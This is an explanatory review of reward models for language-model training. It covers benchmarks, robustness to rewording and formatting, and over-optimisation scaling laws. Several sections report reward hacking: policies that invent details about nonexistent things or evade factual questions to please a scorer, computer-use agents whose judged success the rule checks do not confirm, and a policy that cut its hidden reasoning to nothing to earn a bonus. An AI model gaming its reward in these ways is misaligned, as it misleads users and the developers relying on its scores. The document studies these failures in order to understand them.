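In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a filler clause at the end about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong sentence's score by 0.19, to 4.66.

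Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest reward models of 2024, had an average accuracy of 70.1% on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, but even the best models did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. DPO models did better on the benchmark than comparable scalar reward models, so using a separate scorer does not in itself prevent style from biasing the scores.

### Reworded and reformatted answers

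*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, gives one chosen and one rejected answer for each prompt. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered these examples in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. Some alterations put quotation marks around the text or add spaces before punctuation. Others paraphrase it, introduce typing errors or shorten variable names in Python code. They tested ten of RewardBench's top models, both scalar and generative, on the altered examples and found large drops in accuracy across model types and sizes.

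In the benchmark's maths pairs, every correct answer has its final result in a box, and every wrong answer has it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. That is still well above chance, so the reward models had learned something about mathematics, but part of their original score came from the layout.

To make a reward model more robust, the researchers trained it to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. The table compares it with an ordinary reward model on both the original and the altered pairs.

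| Subject | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, altered | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The accuracy gap between original and altered pairs shrank in every subject, partly because accuracy on the originals fell. On safety, the paraphrase-trained model did worse on both kinds of pair. In the other subjects, it gained 3 to 4 points on the altered pairs.

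Much of that gain came from alterations the reward model was not trained on. On paraphrases alone, the drop in accuracy barely changed for hard chat (from 6.6 points to 6.4) and grew slightly for reasoning (from 4.9 to 5.5). Outputs from a policy aligned with the more robust reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs from a policy aligned with the other.

### New prompts and subjects

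*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the first benchmark. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. In five of its six parts, a scorer must pick the one correct answer out of four. These parts cover factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic, and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth part has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good scorer rates every correct colour above every wrong answer and doesn't strongly prefer one correct colour to another.

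Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop could come from the format, which requires a scorer to rank the correct answer above three wrong answers instead of one. If a scorer ranks the correct answer above any single wrong answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the correct answer above all three only $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the time. Its score falls 17 points even though the scorer and the difficulty of each comparison are unchanged. Errors on the same prompt are probably related, so the format's real effect is likely to be smaller.

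Developers may also have fitted their models to the first version of RewardBench. Scores on the two versions agreed less closely for outside reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

A scorer's performance in a subject depends partly on the language model it started from. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did better at maths than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The choice of preference data had no clear effect on maths but mattered more in other subjects, where one dataset helped with safety and staying on topic and another with factual accuracy. Combining the two datasets gave a better average score than either alone, for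 every starting model.

The evidence on languages is thinner. Razin and colleagues' accuracy figure for translated answers also includes paraphrases.

### Recent scores and what remains hard

The table gives RewardBench 2 results for two generations of a scalar reward model, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and for two language models prompted to judge. The average includes the questions with several right answers.

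| Scorer | Average | Precise instructions | Maths | Factual accuracy | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 73.1 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 69.9 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average score among the models that Malik and colleagues list. All four scorers did worst on precise instructions. The researchers used programs to check whether answers followed these instructions, and a developer could often do the same during training, which makes this weakness less serious.

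Those results date from 2025, and later ones are hard to compare with them. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, excludes questions with several right answers and uses 500 of the remaining cases to develop its method, so its averages are taken over a different set of cases.

Claims of a new best score also need checking for models left out of the comparison. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a generative reward model with 8 billion parameters that lists the differences between two answers, ignores superficial ones such as length, and judges by the rest. It scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, which they call state of the art. Their comparison uses older judges such as GPT-4o and leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. Zhu and colleagues' larger CAMEL model reached 81.9%.

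Reward models still often miss small errors in code. None of the 16 models in the *RIGHTDIFF* comparison scored above 66.6% on the code part of RM-Bench. The comparison also shows again that the first RewardBench is a poor measure of resistance to style. ArmoRM beat the 8-billion-parameter RIGHTDIFF model on RewardBench by 90.4% to 86.1%, but lost to it on RM-Bench by 67.7% to 76.1%.

### Answers from newer models

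A reward model may stay in use after newer models replace the ones whose answers it learned from. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with websites built by coding agents. Visitors to the evaluation platform Arena had voted for one of two websites made from the same request. The researchers trained a scalar reward model based on Qwen-3.5-9B on 20,160 of these votes, then tested it on 6,858 later votes on websites built by newer and more advanced models.

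An AI agent first used each website by clicking and typing, and the reward model then scored the site from a video of that session and the code. It agreed with the voters 70.2% or 70.8% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of evidence but not trained on the votes, agreed with them 69.1% of the time.

Chi and colleagues conclude that a reward model with enough training data from the same domain can be more accurate than a prompted judge and cheaper to run. The lower running cost is plausible for a 9-billion-parameter model that outputs one number. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because the reward model's lead is under 2 points and the researchers chose their judges partly for low cost, so a stronger judge might have closed the gap. Giving the Gemini judge the recorded sessions as well raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 69.1%, a larger difference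 than training made.

The recordings also introduced a distribution shift. A reward model trained on sessions of random clicking was more accurate on sessions from an agent that reacted to what it saw, while one trained on these better sessions did worse on random ones.

The researchers had also removed from the training data any websites that failed to build, so the reward model had no examples of these failures. When they used it to train a policy, they added a separate penalty for websites that didn't build or display. A fixed rule like this is often the simplest remedy when a developer knows what the annotations lack.

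### Other people's preferences

PPE, the benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, includes a diverse set of human preferences and gives some evidence on new annotators. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two scalar reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Skywork's version scored 94.1% on RewardBench but only 56.6% on PPE's human preferences. DeepSeek's scored lower on RewardBench, at 81.7%, but higher on PPE's human preferences, at 68.3%.

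The starting model and the basic design were the same, so the training data probably explains most of the reversal. PPE also has different prompts and noisier labels than RewardBench, and the figures don't show how much of Skywork's drop comes from a change in people's tastes.

Better data can't fully solve this problem. On contested subjects like those in CoVal, two groups may rank the same answers in opposite orders, and a single score can't match both rankings.

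### More and cleaner preference data

The largest gain in the RewardBench 2 table came from new data. Skywork's developers trained the first version on about 80,000 pairs and the second on a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. The average rose by 11 points and the score for precise instructions by 24. A 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 74.7, slightly above the original 8-billion-parameter model, so a larger network can't explain the improvement, though other changes in training may have contributed.

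Adding more data of the same kind helps less. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Training an ordinary reward model on 400,000 samples instead of 40,000 raised its RewardBench average by 3.7 points. Its safety score rose from 59.9% to 74.7%, but its reasoning score fell from 64.8% to 57.9%.

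### Changing how the scorer learns

The same comparison covers several methods that get more out of existing annotations.

| Training method | 40,000 samples | 400,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 64.5% | 68.2% |
| Ensemble | 65.2% | 69.3% |
| Regularised hidden states, published figures | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| Regularised hidden states, Zhou and colleagues' rerun | 73.0% | 73.2% |
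| The same with intra-trajectory consistency | 75.8% | 75.7% |

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. This reduces errors that differ between models, but not errors they share. If every model scores long answers too highly, the average score for those answers will also be too high. Shared errors like this may be why the gain was only about 1 point.

Ordinary reward training can distort what a language model learned earlier, because only the final score affects the loss. To prevent this, hidden-state regularisation also trains the model on text-generation objectives, including a DPO loss, so that its internal representations stay useful for language in general. With 40,000 samples, even the lower published figure for this method beats an ordinary reward model trained on ten times as many. This fits Razin and colleagues' analysis, in which a scalar reward model generalises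 only as well as its hidden representations allow.

Intra-trajectory consistency uses the scores of unfinished answers. Suppose the model that wrote an answer gave its next token a probability $p$. If the reward is the chance that the finished answer will be good, then

$$r_{\text{before}} = p\, r_{\text{after}} + (1-p)\, \bar{r}_{\text{other}}$$

where $r_{\text{before}}$ and $r_{\text{after}}$ are the rewards before and after that token, and $\bar{r}_{\text{other}}$ is the average reward after the alternatives. Take a reward of 0.8 after the token and an average of 0.2 after the others. If $p$ is 0.9, the reward before the token should be 0.74, so the score should hardly move. If $p$ is 0.1, it should be 0.26, and a large jump is reasonable.

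Zhou and colleagues therefore add a training term that uses the answer's label to train the score at every token, which requires no new annotation. The term also pulls neighbouring scores together, more strongly where the next token was predictable. With 40,000 samples, removing the weighting by predictability lowered the average only from 75.8% to 75.2%, whereas removing the influence of neighbouring scores lowered it to 73.5%.

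The advantage was smaller with a stronger starting model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and additional data, the consistency term raised average accuracy from 86.3% to 86.8%. Between policies trained with the two 2-billion-parameter scorers, the new method's policy won 50.6% of comparisons and lost 47.3%. The accuracy figures come from the first RewardBench, where a scorer can identify the correct maths answer from its layout.

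### Spending more computation on each verdict

A scalar reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative reward model can write several different verdicts and combine them. Liu and colleagues built DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model based on Gemma 2, to do this. It writes principles for judging each set of answers, then critiques each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Training rewards the model only if the best answer gets the highest score.

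The system can use more computation by repeating the process and adding up the scores. Suppose three verdicts give answer A scores of 7, 8 and 8 and answer B scores of 8, 6 and 7. B scores higher in the first verdict, but A has the higher total, 23 to 21. A second, scalar reward model can improve the result by estimating which verdicts are reliable and discarding the worse half.

On average over four tests, one sampled verdict was right 67.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 70.6% with eight verdicts and 71.0% with 32. Adding the filter raised it to 72.0% with eight verdicts and 72.8% with 32. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first eight verdicts and the filter.

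The next table compares DeepSeek-GRM with a scalar reward model the researchers trained from the same starting model on all the data it could use. "One verdict" here means the model's most probable output, which did slightly better than a randomly sampled one. RMB is another reward-model benchmark.

| Scorer | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
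| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one verdict | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 verdicts with filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

The generative model's results vary less from one benchmark to another, but even with 32 verdicts it trailed the scalar model on both parts of PPE. Generating 32 verdicts is a lot of computation for an average gain of 4 points if a developer needs millions of scores, and it is hard to justify if the task resembles PPE's.

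### Judges without task-specific training

The RewardBench 2 results only partly support the idea that a prompted judge is safer on unfamiliar examples because it has no annotations to overfit. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Skywork-Reward-V2, a small trained scorer, by 12 points on maths but trailed it by 18 on staying on topic, and Skywork-Reward-V2 had the better average. Both prompted judges in that table date from the first half of 2025, and there are now stronger models. In the OSReward comparison, the prompted Claude Opus 4.8 was more accurate than scorers trained for the task.

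Developers also tune a judge's prompt on labelled examples, and the prompt can overfit them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, had a judge rate the quality of code repositories from 1 to 5. The judge gave exactly the reference score on 80% of the 15 repositories used to tune the prompt, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

If the full set includes the 15 tuning cases, the judge matched about 12 of those (80%) and 16 of the other 39 (41%). But with 15 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 93%, so chance could explain part of the gap.

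The labels also differed, because senior engineers scored 15 of the repositories and a language model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. The drop therefore reflects both new repositories and a new annotator, and Wahi's figures don't show how much each contributed.

Four rounds of edits to the criteria never raised exact agreement on the full set above the original prompt's 46.3%, and it fell as low as 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the wording of the criteria unchanged, raised agreement to 51.9%.

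### Can a learned reward carry over where a policy cannot?

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the field's old assumption that a reward function describes a task more robustly than a policy does and transfers better to new settings. For example, moving the walls of a maze makes a memorised route fail but doesn't change the goal of reaching the exit. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau et al., 2018) found some support for this assumption in a simple grid world. After a reward model was trained to recognise when an agent had carried out an instruction, the agent could adapt to changes in its environment without new expert examples.

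The argument requires the reward model to recognise success in the new setting. In a grid world, a finished arrangement of blocks looks the same however the agent built it. But with a language model, the reward model scores the answer itself, so a new policy can produce inputs that were not in the reward model's training data.

In the first of two tests by Malik and colleagues, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers written by the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. A high-scoring reward model could therefore pick good answers from a policy it wasn't built for.

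The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that shared the policy's starting point and training prompts raised its average to about 60, similar to DPO on the same preference data. These reward models' own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the differences had little effect on the policy's final average.

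Reward models with a different starting point from the policy did much worse, and some of the highest scorers on the benchmark barely improved the policy. Even a small mismatch was enough, since some of these reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 and differs only in its later training. Training a reward model on prompts other than those used in PPO also gave worse results.

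Two other results also suggest that a learned reward does not transfer freely. Leike and colleagues' frozen reward model failed to train a new Atari agent. In Razin and colleagues' tests, the implicit reward did better than the separate reward model on maths and code after chat training.

Preference data and training methods seem to transfer better than a finished reward model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the trained weights. The developer still has to pay for training but can reuse the preference pairs.

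## What happens when the policy is trained against the scorer

A benchmark tests a scorer on a fixed set of answers. During training, the policy keeps generating new ones, and each update makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the scorer overrates them.

Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers cite an invented source, and the reward model scores these answers 2 points higher than the rest, although they are worse. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO. If $\beta$ is 0.5, this factor is about 55 times as large for the answers with invented sources as for the others, and their share rises from 1% to 36%. If $\beta$ is 0.2, their share rises to 99.6%.

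An ordinary test would barely show the error. In 1,000 held-out pairs of the starting policy's answers, only about 20 would include an invented source, so misjudging all of them would lower the reward model's accuracy by only 2 percentage points. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the general problem as prediction with exponential weights, where errors matter more on answers with higher rewards.

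### The over-optimisation curves

Over-optimisation means training against a proxy reward past the point where a more trusted measure, the gold reward, stops rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for human labels at every stage, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

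They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, without any change to the policy's weights. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

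The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The starting policy's average reward counts as zero.

For reinforcement learning with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the slope of the gold reward curve is $a - b - b \ln d$. The slope reaches zero when $\ln d = 1.5$, or $d \approx 4.5$, where the gold reward peaks at about 1.79. By $d \approx 12.2$ the gold reward is back to zero, and the policy is no better than when training began. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$ throughout, so the training reward does not show that the peak has passed.

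The peak is sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak from 1.79 to 3.09 and moves it from $d \approx 4.5$ to $d \approx 10.3$. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly depended on the reward model's size, while $b$ changed smoothly with it. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, so the main effect of a larger scorer is that training can go further before the gold score declines.

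Best-of-$n$ sampling moves the policy much less. Its KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which grows slowly with $n$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 answers per prompt, and returns to zero at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so $d$ is useful for comparing runs of one method but not different methods.

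Simple random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward fell. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. Picking answers with higher proxy scores would then raise the gold reward by half as much as the proxy score, and would never lower it. The errors must therefore be of another kind, such as large mistakes about a few unusual types of answer.

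Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Above that number, more comparisons helped. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the models substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger policy did not exploit the scorer more. It gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

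They also found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the policy settle sooner on the same curve but did not raise the curve. They warn that this may depend on their training settings.

### What later work changed

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

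Gao and colleagues gave no clear formula for how the amount of preference data matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this gap by treating the KL divergence and the number of preference labels as two separate budgets. A developer needs both budgets, because the number of labels determines how far the policy can usefully move.

The gold reward also doesn't always collapse. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies and reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The gold measure was the average of two larger reward models, both versions of Skywork-Reward-V2. For each run they calculated the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward did not confirm:

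$$\text{unconfirmed share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

The unconfirmed share is the fraction of the rise in proxy reward that is not matched by a rise in gold reward. If the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the share is 0.4. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, it averaged between 0.41 and 0.66 for the four combinations of policy and reward model. In one run it was 0.07 after 50 steps, so that run's early gains were mostly real. The gold reward levelled off rather than falling back to its starting value, and it never dropped more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak.

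The researchers credit the plateau to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues left out of most of their runs. This fits the early-stopping result, since a penalty that holds the policy near the peak would produce a plateau. In single runs with other penalties, the gold reward fell 0.067 from its peak under a weaker penalty and at most 0.007 under stronger ones.

More preference data made the reward models harder to exploit. With best-of-64 sampling, the average unconfirmed share fell from 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000.

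Using a policy and a reward model from the same family mattered much less. Reward models overrated answers from their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations more than answers from other families. This bias was present before optimisation, and training didn't increase it. At equal KL divergence, the unconfirmed share was almost identical for related and unrelated pairs, with a difference of 0.002 and a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.10. A separate reward model from another family is therefore weak protection, at least at this size, although the interval doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

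### Why accuracy is not enough

A scorer can rank every answer correctly and still train the policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas policy updates also depend on the reward variance, which is how spread out the scores are over answers the current policy is likely to write.

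In this invented example, a policy writes three answers equally often.

| Answer | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Partly right | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Right | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |

Scorer A ranks all three pairs correctly and Scorer B gets one wrong. Yet the first small policy-gradient step raises average quality 45 times as much with B as with A, because B clearly separates the wrong answer from the others. If training with B continues without a penalty, the policy eventually writes only the partly right answer, and average quality rises, then falls back to its starting value of 0.5. Training with A would lead to the right answer, but very slowly.

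Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward has a lower bound proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this lower bound by ten. They also prove that an almost completely inaccurate scorer can raise true quality faster than a perfect one, but only for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, some policies improved more when trained on a higher-variance proxy than when trained on the true reward.

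Multiplying all of Scorer A's scores by 50 would fix the example, but it wouldn't help a scorer that uses most of its range on terrible answers the policy rarely writes. Rescaling scores within each group of answers, as GRPO does, risks turning tiny and perhaps meaningless differences into full-sized updates.

Variance also depends on the policy, because the same scorer can give one policy's usual answers clearly different scores and another's nearly equal ones. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues' highest-scoring reward models sometimes barely improved a policy with a different starting point. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy measured on other models' answers can also be misleading.

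At zero variance, a prompt teaches nothing. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, met this problem when training a model for English and eight Indian languages at the company Gnani.AI. In one experiment, a judge model scored 70% of the prompts and programs checked the other 30% as right or wrong. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all 16 answers get the same mark is

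$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group will succeed 44% of the time. The training system discarded groups whose attempts all received the same score, which removed 35% to 49% of the program-checked groups and none of the judge-scored ones. This changed the intended 70:30 mixture of judge-scored to program-checked groups to roughly 80:20, and the researchers stopped the run after thirty steps.

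#### Better evaluators that train worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reward models' accuracy with their value for training in creative writing. The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes. This gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts to train smaller generative reward models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of these models reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and half answered immediately.

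At every size, the reward models that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered immediately on a fixed set of human-written stories. The researchers then used both kinds to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs and the reward model labels them. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy reached a higher peak with the reward model that answered immediately.

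The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter policy with reward models of the same size. The figures are Elo ratings, a scale from chess, calculated from the gold judge's comparisons.

| Reward model | Policy's peak rating | Policy's rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately, trained | 961 | – |
| Answers immediately, untrained | 476 | – |
| Reasons first, trained | 803 | 501 |
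| Reasons first, untrained | – | 542 |

Training the reasoning model raised its accuracy on the fixed stories from 60.0% to 83.2%, and the policy trained against it reached a higher peak than the one trained against the untrained model. By step 460, however, the first policy had fallen about 300 points from its peak and was behind the second. On the usual Elo scale, a policy rated 300 points below its opponent wins about 15% of comparisons. A developer who compared the two reward models only at step 460 would conclude that training had made the reward model worse. For the models that answered immediately, training helped throughout.

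Some intermediate versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning reward model trained better policies than later, more accurate versions did. Size helped more reliably than accuracy, since reward models that answered immediately kept improving the 4-billion-parameter policy when they were larger than the policy.

The evidence against written reasoning is weaker than the evidence against relying on accuracy. The two kinds of reward model were also trained differently, with supervised fine-tuning for immediate answers and GRPO for reasoning. The gold judge answered immediately and came from the same model family, so it may share quirks with the immediate-answer reward models, which did better. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

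### What policies learn to exploit

Policies trained against two equally accurate reward models can learn opposite bad habits. Wang, Du and colleagues used a Qwen and a Llama reward model, both trained on answers from the same pool of preference data and each right on 79.8% of held-out pairs. They asked the policies trained against these models 300 ordinary factual questions and about 300 questions on studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

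| Policy | Reward model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered | Answered factual questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, so policies trained against it learned to invent them. Policies trained against the Llama reward model learned to explain how one might look up the answer instead of giving it, because that model gave higher scores to responses that seemed diligent. A test for fabrication alone would have missed this second problem and made the Llama reward model look very successful.

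Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion did not become more common. Neither reward model penalised it, but neither gave it a higher score. Bad behaviour that a scorer fails to penalise is therefore most dangerous when it also raises the score, as with OpenAI's goblins.

#### Agents that only seem to finish their tasks

A program can sometimes check whether a computer-using agent has completed its task. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B against three judge systems, including their own, and used such rule-based checks to monitor the training. The tasks were in a web browser, presentation software and the operating system. The first three columns of figures give changes over 75 training steps, in percentage points. The last column gives the success rate on separate test tasks, measured by the rule-based checks and averaged over five evaluations during training.

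| Source of the reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the rules' pass rate | Rise not confirmed by the rules | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 30.2% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1% |

Five-sixths of the improvement measured by CUAJudge did not appear when the rules scored the attempts. At the start, CUAJudge passed 7.4 points fewer attempts than the rules did, so a check before training would have suggested a cautious judge. By the end, it passed 17.7 points more.

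OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but it was much stricter than the rules throughout, and the policy learned little from it. SeekJudge had a slightly larger unconfirmed rise and the best test results. Across two policies and three types of task, policies trained with SeekJudge had a success rate on test tasks 3.3 percentage points higher than policies trained on the rules, with a standard error of 1.15 points.

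SeekJudge had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had fitted its final score to the rules' verdicts on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policies. When they removed this advantage in one setting, the policy trained on SeekJudge still beat the one trained on the rules, by 36.5% to 30.4%.

The rules can also be wrong. On another benchmark, a person rechecked 71 cases where the rules and a strong judge disagreed, and agreed with the judge in 48. So some of the unconfirmed rise may be real progress, but errors in the rules are unlikely to explain a gap that grew by 25 points during training.

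#### A strong judge that damaged translation

Raj and colleagues trained a 26-billion-parameter generative judge that scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a 235-billion-parameter judge. They used their judge to train an experimental version of their model that the company did not release.

The policy improved by 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a test of general knowledge, but it lost abilities that the judge's reward did not protect. When asked to translate into English, it wrote in the Latin script only 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and often copied the Indian-language source text. This happened even though the reward included a term for using a consistent script.

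The policy also lost between 24 and 38 points on tests that ask for a short extract from a passage. In this case much of the ability was still there, but a habit that suits conversation had spread to these tests. The policy put the right words in a full sentence, and the tests penalise extra words.

An attempt to save computation went wrong in a similar way. The judge never saw the policy's hidden reasoning, so the researchers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning. The average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores went up. The researchers then replaced the bonus with a penalty that applied only above a generous length limit.

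These failures can also occur without a learned judge. The company trained its released model only on tasks with checkable results and did not reward it for using the right language. On one test of reading in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

The researchers partly repaired the judge-trained model by distillation. The earlier version of the policy, which still had the lost habits, served as the teacher by supplying its probabilities for each next token in the damaged model's answers. This recovered 81% of the losses across six benchmarks and kept most of the gains on several others, but it lowered scores by up to 5 points on some tests that had needed no repair. The method works only if the developer has kept a version from before the damage.

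### Frozen and updated scorers

A frozen scorer gives the same answer the same score throughout training, which makes results easy to compare, but it becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change. Updating the scorer can keep it reliable, but only if a source outside the training loop supplies new information about which answers are good.

Fresh labels on the policy's latest answers are the safest source, but they have to be paid for throughout training. Ye and Benton recovered most or all of the possible gain by updating with expert feedback on such answers. Wang, Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating the cycle of labelling and training reduced over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the last.

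Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, try to update the reward model without new labels. Their method, SAVE, gives the reward model a second output that predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. For each new answer, the method compares the score with this average:

$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score for the answer and $V$ is the predicted average. Answers well above the average become positive examples and answers well below it become negative ones. An update then pushes the positive examples' scores up relative to the average and the negative ones' down. The policy trains on the new scores, writes more answers, and the cycle repeats.

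Suppose the predicted average is 1.0 and three answers score 2.2, 1.1 and 0.3. Early in training, SAVE would treat the answer at 2.2 as good and the one at 0.3 as bad, and might discard the one at 1.1 as too close to the average. The threshold falls during training, so later updates include answers closer to the average.

SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. With the improved reward model, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.7% to 54.2%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, rose from 30.2% to 33.9%.

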